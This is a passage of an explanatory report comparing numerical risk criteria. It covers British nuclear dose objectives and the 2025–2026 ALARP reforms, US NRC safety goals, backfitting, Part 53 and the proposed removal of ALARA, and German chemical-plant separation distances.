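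Only two of the eighteen sets of values are law: the yearly radiation dose limits of 20 millisieverts (mSv) for workers and 1 mSv for the public, which follow international recommendations. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The other levels are ONR policy. An old plant that exceeds one of these levels may keep operating only if there is no reasonable way to reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce it soon. Otherwise, ONR will consider shutting it down.

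For anyone living off the site, the objective in normal operation is 0.02 mSv a year. ONR derived it from HSE's one in a million and a standard assumption about radiation, the linear no-threshold model. The model holds that any dose, however small, adds to the chance of a fatal cancer in proportion to its size, at 5% per sievert. The dose that corresponds to a risk of one in a million is therefore

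10⁻⁶ / 0.05 per sievert = 2 × 10⁻⁵ sieverts = 0.02 mSv.

The calculation counts a cancer death decades from now the same as an accidental death this year. It also extends the model to doses far below those at which researchers can observe any effect. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which developed the system most countries use, acknowledges that this extrapolation is uncertain.

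The formula can also convert the legal dose limits into risks, to compare them with HSE's boundaries. A worker who receives the full 20 mSv in a year incurs a risk of 0.02 × 0.05 = 10⁻³, equal to the upper boundary for workers. A neighbour who receives the full 1 mSv incurs a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the upper boundary for the public.

The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives separate figures for accidents. The upper and lower values for any individual's risk of death from radiation in an accident are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year. The draft also gives upper and lower values for the total frequency of accidents at a facility, in bands based on the dose someone off the site could receive. The upper value is 10⁻⁴ a year for accidents that could give a dose of more than 1,000 mSv, and 10⁻² a year for doses between 10 and 100 mSv. In each band the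 lower value is a hundred times smaller than the upper value.

These bands resemble Farmer's curve, except that ONR adds up the frequencies of all the accidents in a band, so an analyst gains nothing by splitting a sequence into several. For workers on the site, ONR applies similar bands to each accident separately, so splitting a sequence can still make it appear to meet the limits.

For accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, the upper value is 10⁻⁵ a year for a whole nuclear site and the lower is 10⁻⁷. The upper value is ten times stricter than the line 0.01/N, which gives 10⁻⁴ at 100 deaths. ONR counts immediate deaths and also cancer deaths far away and years later. The lower value, at which inspectors may stop pressing for further reductions, equals the Dutch group-risk line at 100 deaths.

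### The complaint about a ratchet

In November 2025 the Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, accepted the ALARP principle but reported that companies and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and forget "reasonably practicable". It said the principle now sometimes forced risks ever lower, at great cost and for negligible benefit.

In the process it describes, one reactor gets an extra safety feature, perhaps because it suited that design. Inspectors come to regard the feature as good practice and ask the next developer about it. That developer could argue that its design does not need the feature, but installs it because arguing may take longer. The standard rises, although nobody has shown that the risk was too high. The Taskforce found that most ALARP assessments in the industry are qualitative, and without figures for costs and benefits, a developer has little basis for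 objecting.

Its best example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese-built type Hitachi-GE submitted for approval in Britain. The spent fuel pool was on an upper deck, as is normal for such reactors. Some inspectors objected, citing Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor where operators may lift fuel containers no more than 30 centimetres. They discussed alternatives, including a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The developer also added filters to the ventilation system, which lowered doses by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters reduced a person's yearly risk by about five in a billion.

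The numerical targets have moved in the same direction. When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR notes that estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly. This is the clearest evidence in the review of a ratchet, in which good performance leads to stricter objectives.

The Taskforce's other criticisms of the 0.02 mSv objective are weaker. It points out that the average person already receives more than a hundred times that dose. But under the model behind the objective, the average dose of 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, above the level HSE considers unacceptable when a company imposes it on the public. So a comparison with background radiation cannot by itself show that a dose from a power station is small enough. The Taskforce's argument from regional differences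 is stronger. People in Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, receive about 8.3 mSv a year, and few of them would move to escape it.

It also says other countries are less strict, citing Canadian and Japanese operators, who typically plan for a public dose of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year. Those figures are ceilings for planning a site, and operators still have to reduce doses below them as far as is reasonable. The British objective is the level at which the regulator stops asking for further reductions, so it ought to be lower than a ceiling.

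Defenders of the system reply that the objectives were never binding and that inspectors only use them to decide when to stop. The Taskforce argues that inspectors and operators both treat them as targets, because ONR described them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". Both are probably right. ONR's stated policy was that an operator might be justified in stopping before it reached the objective, and might also have to go beyond it. But a company that wants a licence has a strong reason to aim for the number at which inspectors stop.

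Some of the Taskforce's evidence suggests that the law already allows more than companies ask for. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pushed for a simpler treatment of earthquakes at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months without any change to the rules. The Taskforce calls the problem systemic, meaning that no single participant can easily change it.

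Campaigners are worried about how far a correction might go. According to DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026) minutes, groups opposed to new reactors asked the energy department in May 2026 how the government defined "proportionate" for radiation, and what allowance it had made for women's greater sensitivity. Officials said that no definition existed yet and that the public dose limit would stay at 1 mSv. The minutes record no reply about women. Their sensitivity affects the arithmetic because 5% per sievert is an average for the whole population, so a more sensitive group reaches a one-in-a-million risk at a dose below 0.02 mSv.

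### How much "grossly" adds

The Taskforce also wanted to change the test from Edwards. It cited Baker v Quantum Clothing, a 2011 Supreme Court case about knitting factory workers whose hearing had been damaged by noise. In that case, Lord Mance wrote that "gross disproportion" was "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that required employers only to do what was reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk*, a note on the review by the law firm Burges Salmon, attributes this view to the Court, though the sentence it quotes includes the words "in my view". The Taskforce says that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. HSE's guidance still relies on Edwards.

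The Taskforce proposed that the government settle the matter with secondary legislation under the 1974 Act. A measure would be required if it was proportionate to the risk, and the law would list what to consider:

- the nature and likelihood of the hazard
- how many people it could harm, and how badly
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- official guidance
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

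It noted that other countries do without the word "gross" and called Britain an outlier.

For the invented plant, this could reverse the result. The monitoring system costs three times what it is worth, so a company could argue that it is disproportionate, though not grossly so. The company would no longer have to show that the costs far outweigh the benefits. The outcome still isn't certain, because the proposed list goes beyond money and an inspector might stress that 40 people could die together.

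Whether that is an improvement depends largely on how far one trusts the estimates. HSE defends the higher hurdle as a deliberate "bias on the side of safety" that partly makes up for imprecise figures, which are least reliable for rare accidents with severe consequences. When two competent teams' estimates can differ by a factor of 100, a proportion factor of 3 or 10 looks like a modest margin. The argument is much weaker for routine doses and ordinary workplace hazards, whose frequencies and costs are better known. A factor that rose with the uncertainty of the estimate as well as the size of the risk would answer more of the Taskforce's complaint, but neither HSE nor the Taskforce proposes one.

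### The reforms of 2026

In March 2026, the government replied in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), agreeing that the sector had drifted into excessive caution and calling the 0.02 mSv objective "overly conservative". The Taskforce had wanted to drop the word "grossly", but the government promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026, after a consultation. In the UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers told Parliament that the change would clarify proportionality for the nuclear sector without reducing protection for workers or the public.

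Limiting the change to one sector may be difficult. The 1974 Act covers every employer, and the phrase the government wants to define comes from coal mining. In May, energy department officials told campaigners they were still working out with the business department how a definition would affect other industries.

The Taskforce had also asked the government to define what is tolerable and broadly acceptable in the nuclear sector, and then to direct ONR to treat any risk below the lower boundary as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. Operators would then have had almost no duty to reduce risk further once it was below that boundary. The government referred the definitions to an independent expert panel, which was to say how the nuclear sector should apply HSE's framework. It told the panel not to change the framework, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold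 model, which an American executive order had recently called into question. Regulators would then adjust their guidance, and the government reserved the right to go further if the result fell short.

The panel was due to report by June 2026. ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings on 27 July, when ONR opened a consultation on new Safety Assessment Principles. ONR said it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings.

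ONR's draft replaces "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels". The new names respond to the complaint that people aim for whatever a regulator calls an objective. Under the draft, inspectors would not seek further improvements when the risk is below a focus level and the estimate is credible, and operators would choose their own measures of risk.

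The legal duty is unchanged. ONR says that its framework has no legal status, and its ALARP guide for inspectors says that a court may make the final decision on whether an operator has complied. An operator below the focus level can expect not to hear from ONR, but the Taskforce's proposed direction would have given it more legal protection than that expectation does.

ONR also raised four of the dose values.

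| Person and situation | Objective, 2014 | Focus level, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.5 mSv a year |
| Anyone off the site, normal operation | 0.02 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year |
| Person on the site, accident that the design must withstand | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Person off the site, accident that the design must withstand | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

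The new value of 0.1 mSv for the public does not fit the rest of the draft. At 5% per sievert, it corresponds to a risk of five in a million a year, but the draft describes a focus level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region and still puts that boundary at one in a million. ONR bases the new value on the doses found around existing sites and expected from modern designs, and on how accurately doses can be measured. These are sensible reasons for not seeking smaller doses, but they concern what is practicable, whereas the old objective could be traced to a stated view of how much risk is too little to matter.

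The draft does not change the frequencies for severe accidents, including the one for 100 or more deaths. The loosening therefore applies to small doses, both routine doses and those from accidents that the design must withstand. The Taskforce's evidence was strongest for routine doses. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the date for the final version.

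The government also intends to legislate so that ONR can consider climate, economic growth and national security when it carries out its functions. HSE's view in 2001 was that ministers, not a safety regulator, should weigh the wider benefits of an activity. The Taskforce calculated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and it complained that regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions. The legislation would add these wider factors to Lord Justice Asquith's balancing of risk against sacrifice, in which sacrifice has until now meant only the money, time and trouble of the company that runs the plant.

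## The United States: safety goals that are not legal limits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, but a reactor that misses them can keep its licence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define that phrase, and the NRC has declined to turn it into a number. The NRC uses the goals mainly to decide how much more to require of plants that already comply with its rules. It usually has to justify requiring further safety improvements, whereas in Britain the company has to justify not making them.

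### From accident scenarios to a trial goal

For about twenty years American regulators licensed reactors without estimating their risk. Under their deterministic approach, they chose a set of accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required each design to cope. They also relied on defence in depth, several layers of protection that back each other up. If a plant met these requirements, regulators concluded that it posed "no undue risk", which they equated with adequate protection. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody quantified the remaining risk, and no method for doing so existed before 1975.

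The Reactor Safety Study supplied a method that year, probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The study did not address how much risk was acceptable, as Travers (2001) points out in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, an NRC staff paper.

In 1973 the regulator's staff had already proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. They counted an accident as serious if it gave people off the site more than the dose in the siting rules. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews the regulator's work, proposed the same frequency for a far worse accident, one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

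In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Within two months the advisory committee recommended quantitative safety goals. Both official inquiries into the accident then urged the NRC to explain its approach to safety more clearly.

The committee's proposal, from October 1980, was more elaborate than anything the NRC later adopted. Each criterion had an upper number, above which a risk was unacceptable, and a lower number as the goal, much as in the British scheme eight years later. For large-scale melting of the fuel, the goal was 10⁻⁴ per reactor a year. The committee compared the risk to society with the risk from coal, estimating that air pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper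 limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Below these limits, operators would have had to keep reducing risk as long as doing so cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted.

The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient works as an exponent, as it usually does in such formulas, an accident with 100 early deaths counts as about 250 deaths. This aversion to large accidents is mild compared with that of the Dutch line, which has a slope of −2.

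Industry proposals also show how little the new method settled. General Atomic, a reactor company, offered two alternative lines for societal risk. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, one allowed accidents that cause 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, argued that owners who wanted to protect an expensive plant would often demand more safety than the public did. He still wanted the NRC to set the rules for equipment that protects only the neighbours, such as the heavy containment building around the reactor.

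The NRC published a proposal in 1982 and, in 1983, a revised version for a two-year trial. The 1983 version had two goals stated in words, two numerical objectives for deaths, a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ a year on the probability of a large-scale core melt, and a guideline that a safety measure was worth $1,000 for each person-rem it averted. (A person-rem is one rem, or 10 mSv, received by one person.) The NRC had also made one significant change to the wording of the goals, deleting the requirement that risks to society be "as low as reasonably achievable".

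During the trial the staff could not use the goals in licensing, and opponents of a plant could not litigate them at hearings. The staff compared some past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, but the result depended on how one applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

### The two goals in numbers

The final policy statement of August 1986 kept both goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

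The NRC uses two objectives to judge whether plants achieve the goals. Each caps the risk from a plant at 0.1% of a risk that people already face. A licensing method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into yearly probabilities, and dividing those probabilities by 0.001 gives the existing risks they are based on.

| | Prompt deaths from a reactor accident | Cancer deaths from the plant |
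|---|---|---|
| Population | Average individual within 1 mile of the site boundary | People within 10 miles of the site |
| Background risk | Other fatal accidents, about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year | Cancer from all other causes, about 2 × 10⁻³ a year |
| Objective (0.1%) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year |

The NRC chose 0.1% so that people who live or work near a plant would have no special cause for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. As in the Netherlands, this reasoning makes the number easy to accept but does not justify that particular number. The Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶ is 1% of the death rate of the healthiest age group. The NRC applied 0.1% to larger background risks, which gave half the Dutch figure for prompt deaths and twice the Dutch figure for cancer.

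The American objective also applies only to the average risk among people within a mile of the plant boundary, so a family at the fence can face a risk above 5 × 10⁻⁷ if its neighbours face less. (If nobody lives within a mile, analysts assume one resident a mile from the boundary.) The Dutch limit applies at every point where someone might build a house, so a single house inside the contour is a violation. The 1983 version of the American goals averaged cancer risk over 50 miles, which would have lowered the figure by including millions of people who would receive very little radiation. The NRC reduced the radius to 10 miles on the advice of its staff and the advisory committee.

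The committee also noted in 1985 that the cancer objective does not measure risk to society, because it does not depend on how many people the plant could harm. The objective for prompt deaths has the same limitation. A reactor that exposed its neighbours to the same risk as the villagers in the first section's invented example, 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, would meet that objective even if the village grew tenfold, although an accident would then kill ten times as many people. American policy takes population into account through its preference for remote sites and its emergency planning, which are not part of the two objectives.

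The objectives count only deaths. In 1997 and again in 2000, the NRC staff pointed out that contaminated land can be a major consequence of an accident, as Chernobyl had shown. But the tools for predicting it were weak, and the staff did not propose a number. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a majority of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. In 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

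### Core damage and large releases

To check a plant against the health objectives, an analyst has to calculate how far radiation would spread, where people would be and how many would die. Regulators wanted substitutes they could check inside the plant, and the most important is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged. The trial version of the policy set a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ a year. The final 1986 statement left it out, but in 1990 the commissioners called the same figure a very useful benchmark for judging rules on accident prevention. If 100 reactors each just met it, one core would be severely damaged every century on average.

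Core damage harms the public only if radioactive material escapes. The 1986 statement therefore proposed, for further study, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. It did not define the term, and the staff spent several years trying to do so. Their most natural definition was a release that could kill at least one person off the site. That definition would have made the guideline far stricter than the health objective it stood in for. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile and a release kills one of them. At a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, the average individual risk is 10⁻⁹ a year, which is 500 times lower than the objective. In 1993 the staff reported a gap of several orders of magnitude, and the NRC abandoned the attempt.

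The replacement came from the Electric Power Research Institute, which in 1995 defined a large *early* release. In the NRC's later wording, this is a major release that escapes before people nearby can effectively evacuate, so that some of them might die promptly. The staff proposed a guideline of 10⁻⁵ a year, which they had estimated from existing risk assessments as the level needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths. The ratio between the two numbers shows what that estimate assumes:

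5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.05.

A plant at the large-early-release guideline of 10⁻⁵ a year meets the objective if such a release would have at most a 5% chance of killing the average person within a mile. The guideline is also consistent with the core-damage guideline of 10⁻⁴ a year if containment fails early in one core-damage accident out of ten.

Since 1997 these two figures have largely replaced the health objectives in decisions about operating reactors. An owner that uses a risk assessment to justify a change to its plant compares the plant with both figures. If core damage frequency is above 10⁻⁴, or the frequency of a large early release is above 10⁻⁵, the NRC expects the change to lower that frequency or leave it unchanged.

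Neither figure appears in the policy statement. The staff drafted a revision in 2001 that would have added them, but the commissioners declined to issue it. In 1990 the commissioners had applauded manufacturers for beginning to design new reactors for a stricter core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵, but said they would not make that target a requirement.

### Adequate protection and the price of improvements

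An operator that complies with the NRC's rules is presumed to provide adequate protection. If new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the NRC can demand more. In 1990 the commissioners described adequate protection as a judgement about one plant on one site, and reserved the safety goals for generic questions such as whether a regulation is strict enough. They saw no need to define the term generally or link it directly to the goals.

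The advisory committee had wanted an indirect link. It argued in 1989 that if plants built under the regulations meet the goals as a group, the regulations are adequate, and an individual plant only has to comply with the regulations. This would have given the public a rough idea of how much risk the law allows. Under the commissioners' approach, a resident can find out whether a plant complies and look up its estimated core damage frequency, but no document gives the frequency at which protection would stop being adequate.

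The goals have most effect when the NRC wants existing plants to add or change something, which it calls backfitting. If the change goes beyond adequate protection, the backfit rule allows the NRC to require it only when it would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. The staff normally judge whether an increase is substantial by how much the change reduces core damage frequency. A reduction of 10⁻⁴ or more clearly qualifies, and whether a smaller one does depends partly on how likely the containment is to fail.

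Suppose an old reactor has a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and a new backup power supply would lower it to 10⁻⁴. The reduction of 2 × 10⁻⁴ passes the first test. For the second test, suppose that an accident would expose the surrounding population to 500,000 person-rem on average and that the plant has 20 years left to run. NRC guidance treats $5,200, in 2014 dollars, as a reasonable amount to spend to avert one person-rem.

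- Exposure averted: 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 20 × 500,000 = 2,000 person-rem.
- Value of averting it: 2,000 × $5,200 = $10.4 million.

If it counted only health benefits, the NRC could require the power supply at a cost of $8 million but not at $15 million. A British operator would probably have to install it at either price, because even $15 million is less than one and a half times the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion. If the reactor's core damage frequency were only 2 × 10⁻⁵, no improvement could reduce it by more than that, which is a fifth of the reduction the NRC staff treat as clearly substantial.

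The backfit rule therefore works against the ratchet that the British Taskforce complained about. The regulator cannot expect a plant to add a feature because another plant has it, without showing what the feature would achieve. The drawback is that an operator has less reason to look for improvements itself. The NRC's review of a sample of risk assessments, reported in 1990, found plants that were already better than the health objectives, so any further improvement would have to pass the cost test.

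### What the numbers leave out

In the 1986 statement the NRC chose to compare mean estimates with the objectives, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that a plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻³. The most likely value is ten times better than the benchmark. But the mean is

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴,

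which just misses it. A mean therefore penalises a plant for what its analysts don't know, as long as they admit that they don't know it. It gives no protection against a type of accident that they have not thought of.

The NRC responded to that problem by keeping its older rules. It told readers of the statement to treat the objectives as aiming points, to support probabilistic results with deterministic arguments, and to go on requiring defence in depth. In March 1986, while the NRC was still preparing the statement, the advisory committee had complained that it could find no proper guidance on how to use such uncertain results in a specific decision. The assessments also mostly miss how well people run the plant. The commissioners acknowledged in 1990 that this was vital to safety and that they could not quantify it in the same way as the other objectives.

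The 1983 statement left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The NRC said it had no basis for measuring those risks, but promised to do everything necessary to keep them very low. The 1986 goals also leave them out. Travers described the goals then in force as covering reactor accidents and not sabotage, and his draft revision, which kept most of the 1986 text, gave the same reason for the omission as the 1983 statement.

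The American goals exclude sabotage for a good reason. An analyst can estimate how often a pump fails from the record of many pumps, but a saboteur chooses the moment and adapts to the defences. A plant can therefore meet both objectives while its total risk, including sabotage, is higher by an amount nobody has estimated. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melted core leads to a large release, because sabotage and earthquakes made it hard to prove that melting was much rarer than 10⁻⁴. The exclusion matters to anyone who takes the American goals as a model for AI, where deliberate misuse is among the main concerns.

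### Part 53: a metric without a number

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The existing rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, and core damage frequency makes little sense for some newer designs because their fuel is liquid from the start. The NRC responded with Part 53 of the federal nuclear regulations, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Developers can still apply under the older rules.

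Part 53 sets a fixed number for the accidents that a design must withstand. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives it as a dose of 25 rem (250 mSv) over two hours at the edge of the exclusion area. For other events, including rarer and more severe ones, the applicant must present "comprehensive risk metrics" and show that the plant meets the objectives attached to them. *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires these objectives to be acceptable to the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety, but sets no numerical probability. The applicant's analysis may use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or both.

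The two health objectives are not in the new rule's safety criteria. NRC officials told reporters in March that they had changed a proposal about health objectives after public comments, but Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) does not report what changed or why. The idea of leaving the metrics open predates the final rule. In December 2024, while the NRC was still taking comments, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) asked regulators and industry to hold workshops to agree on specific metrics. It also stressed that meeting a risk metric would not by itself establish adequate protection.

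In practice many applicants will probably still use the 1986 figures. The licensing method that the NRC endorsed in 2020, which Morgan Lewis describes as central to Part 53, adds up the risk from all the events it considers and compares the totals with 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It also plots groups of accident sequences on a graph of frequency against dose, with a target line that resembles Farmer's curve. One point on the line is 750 rem at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The NRC has cautioned that the line is not a limit, and an applicant may propose another method.

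Part 53 thus requires applicants who choose this route to state a risk objective and meet it, which the older policy never did. Two plants could therefore hold licences based on different objectives, and the difference may matter most near cities. Part 53 keeps the preference for thinly populated areas but lets an applicant justify a more crowded site by weighing risks and benefits to society. The 1986 objectives do not measure population density, so applicants who use them would need some further argument for such a site, and the NRC has no F-N line for them to use.

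### The proposal to drop ALARA

The safety goals mainly concern accidents. For routine exposure, American rules limit doses to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year for workers and 0.1 rem (1 mSv) for the public, and add a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which resembles the British ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it, and to consider fixed limits below which radiation would count as safe.

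The NRC accepted half of this. Its proposal removes ALARA but keeps the model because, as Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, no alternative has enough scientific support. The NRC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July and said that ALARA added cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety.

*NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) describes a "graded approach" that would replace the general duty with specific steps at specific doses. Workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year must already have training, and above 0.5 rem the employer must monitor their dose. An operator could skip the analysis of public doses below 0.025 rem (0.25 mSv) a year. Above that, it could use a cost-benefit calculation, for example at $5,200 per person-rem, to decide whether more protection is worthwhile.

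That price implies about $10 million per death prevented, assuming a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, so the proposal doesn't undervalue lives by the usual standards. But it would let an operator stop looking for reasonable reductions once the dose reaches a published figure, whereas ALARA requires the operator to keep looking however low the dose. ONR's draft raised the corresponding British figure the same summer, but only to 0.1 mSv, and it kept the legal duty to keep looking.

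NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defends the change by comparing ALARA to a rule that tells people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation physicist Emily Caffrey agrees that ALARA, though a fair idea, forced companies into ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argues that without ALARA companies lose their incentive to keep the practices that protected people.

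The analogy works only if the limit is already low enough to be safe, which isn't obvious under the NRC's own model. A dose of 1 mSv a year corresponds to a yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 25 times the cancer objective of 1986. The two measure different things, since the limit protects the most exposed person and the objective is an average. But ALARA helped push operators to work at risk levels between them. The NRC says its dose limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. That can be true even though the model predicts some deaths, because about 40% of Americans develop cancer anyway and no study could detect so small an increase.

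The limits are also not quite as fixed as the NRC's announcement suggests. The general limits would stay the same, but a new procedure would allow some workers to receive twice the annual limit in one year, as long as their five-year total stays within five times the annual limit. Operators could also apply for a higher public limit in individual cases, and the proposal would remove the current 0.5 rem ceiling on such requests.

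Nieh expects no major changes at today's large reactors, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding*. Current licence holders would not have to alter their programmes, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Nieh expects developers of small reactors to benefit most, since they would know in advance how much shielding is enough. The public could comment until 31 August, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department, which oversees its own reactors, has already stopped using ALARA, and did so without a public rulemaking.

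### Chemical plants

Federal law sets no numerical limit on the probability that a chemical plant will kill a neighbour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program under the Clean Air Act, which requires operators to assess their hazards, prevent accidental releases and plan for emergencies. The agency tightened the programme in 2017 and revised it again two years later, saying in *Accidental release prevention requirements: risk management programs under the Clean Air Act* (2019) that it would do better to improve the performance of a subset of facilities. If the invented plant stood in the United States, neither its villagers' estimated risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year nor the pessimistic estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ would exceed any federal limit.

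## Germany and France: scenarios and probability classes instead of a single limit

To decide how close homes may stand to a chlorine plant, German planners usually assume a leak through a hole 25 millimetres wide, calculate how far the gas would spread, and try to keep homes beyond that distance. They do not calculate how often such a leak would happen, and German law sets no tolerable yearly probability of death for people living nearby. France used a similar method until a factory exploded in Toulouse in 2001. French authorities now classify accidents by probability as well as severity, but they still have no single limit like the Dutch one, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

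### From a hole to a distance

Section 50 of Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, which implements the European Seveso directive, requires planners to keep the effects of major accidents away from homes, public buildings and important roads as far as possible. The Act gives no distances, but the Kommission für Anlagensicherheit, an expert commission that advises the environment ministry, recommends some in its *Empfehlungen für Abstände zwischen Betriebsbereichen nach der Störfall-Verordnung und schutzbedürftigen Gebieten* (2010), which it offers as a working aid.

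The commission uses accidents of different sizes for different purposes. To get a licence, an operator must show that no accident with a reasonably foreseeable cause would seriously endanger the nearest neighbours. Emergency services prepare for far worse, up to the loss of everything in the largest tank. Planners use accidents between these two sizes. A well-run plant should have eliminated the causes of these accidents, but they still happen, so German engineers call them *Dennoch* ("nevertheless") accidents.

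For a site where no plant exists yet, the calculation for a toxic gas such as chlorine goes like this:

1. The analyst assumes a leak of 490 square millimetres, the area of a hole 25 millimetres across, which lasts ten minutes.
2. A formula gives the outflow from the pressure and density of the liquid. For chlorine it is 10.6 kilograms a second.
3. A dispersion model follows the gas over flat, built-up land in average weather, with a wind of 3 metres a second.
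4. The distance ends where nearly everyone could breathe the gas for an hour without irreversible harm and without losing the ability to protect themselves. For chlorine, that is at 3 parts per million.

The result for chlorine is 1,343 metres. The commission sorts substances into four classes, with distances of 200, 500, 900 and 1,500 metres, so chlorine falls in the 1,500-metre class and ammonia, at 398 metres, in the 500-metre class. The end points are a heat radiation of 1.6 kW/m² for fires and a pressure wave of 0.1 bar for explosions.

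The commission also published results for other holes and for bad weather, with a wind of 1 metre a second and stable air that disperses the gas poorly. For chlorine they are:

| Diameter of the hole | Distance in average weather | Distance in bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 503 m | 1,543 m |
| 15 mm | 780 m | 2,441 m |
| 25 mm | 1,343 m | 4,225 m |
| 50 mm | 2,730 m | 8,493 m |

The four standard distances serve only as a first check. If a developer wants to build closer to an existing plant, an expert examines the plant and chooses a leak that suits its equipment, normally from a hole at least 10 millimetres wide. The expert uses the most common local wind speed and accounts for measures that would limit the effects.

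Suppose a town wants to build flats 800 metres from a chlorine plant, where the usual wind is 3 metres a second. The flats are 20 metres beyond the required distance if the expert assumes a 15-millimetre hole, but more than 500 metres too close if the expert assumes a hole of the standard size.

Even then, the town may not have to refuse. German courts treat the separation of homes and hazards as an important consideration that a town must balance against others, so an urgent need for infrastructure that cannot go elsewhere may outweigh it. A Dutch municipality cannot make that trade-off inside the 10⁻⁶ contour. A German town cannot make a properly licensed plant pay for changes to make room for housing, though the town or the developer may offer to pay for them.

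The commission's distances do not apply to existing homes, and the commission advises against applying them strictly in old districts where homes and factories developed side by side. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that the duty to consider distances extends beyond land-use plans, as the Fachkommission Städtebau (2018), a committee of German building officials, notes in its guidance. German law has since adopted the term "appropriate safety distance". The Umweltbundesamt's *Planspiel TA Abstand* (2021) reports a trial run of a technical instruction on how to set this distance.

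### The Kalkar decision

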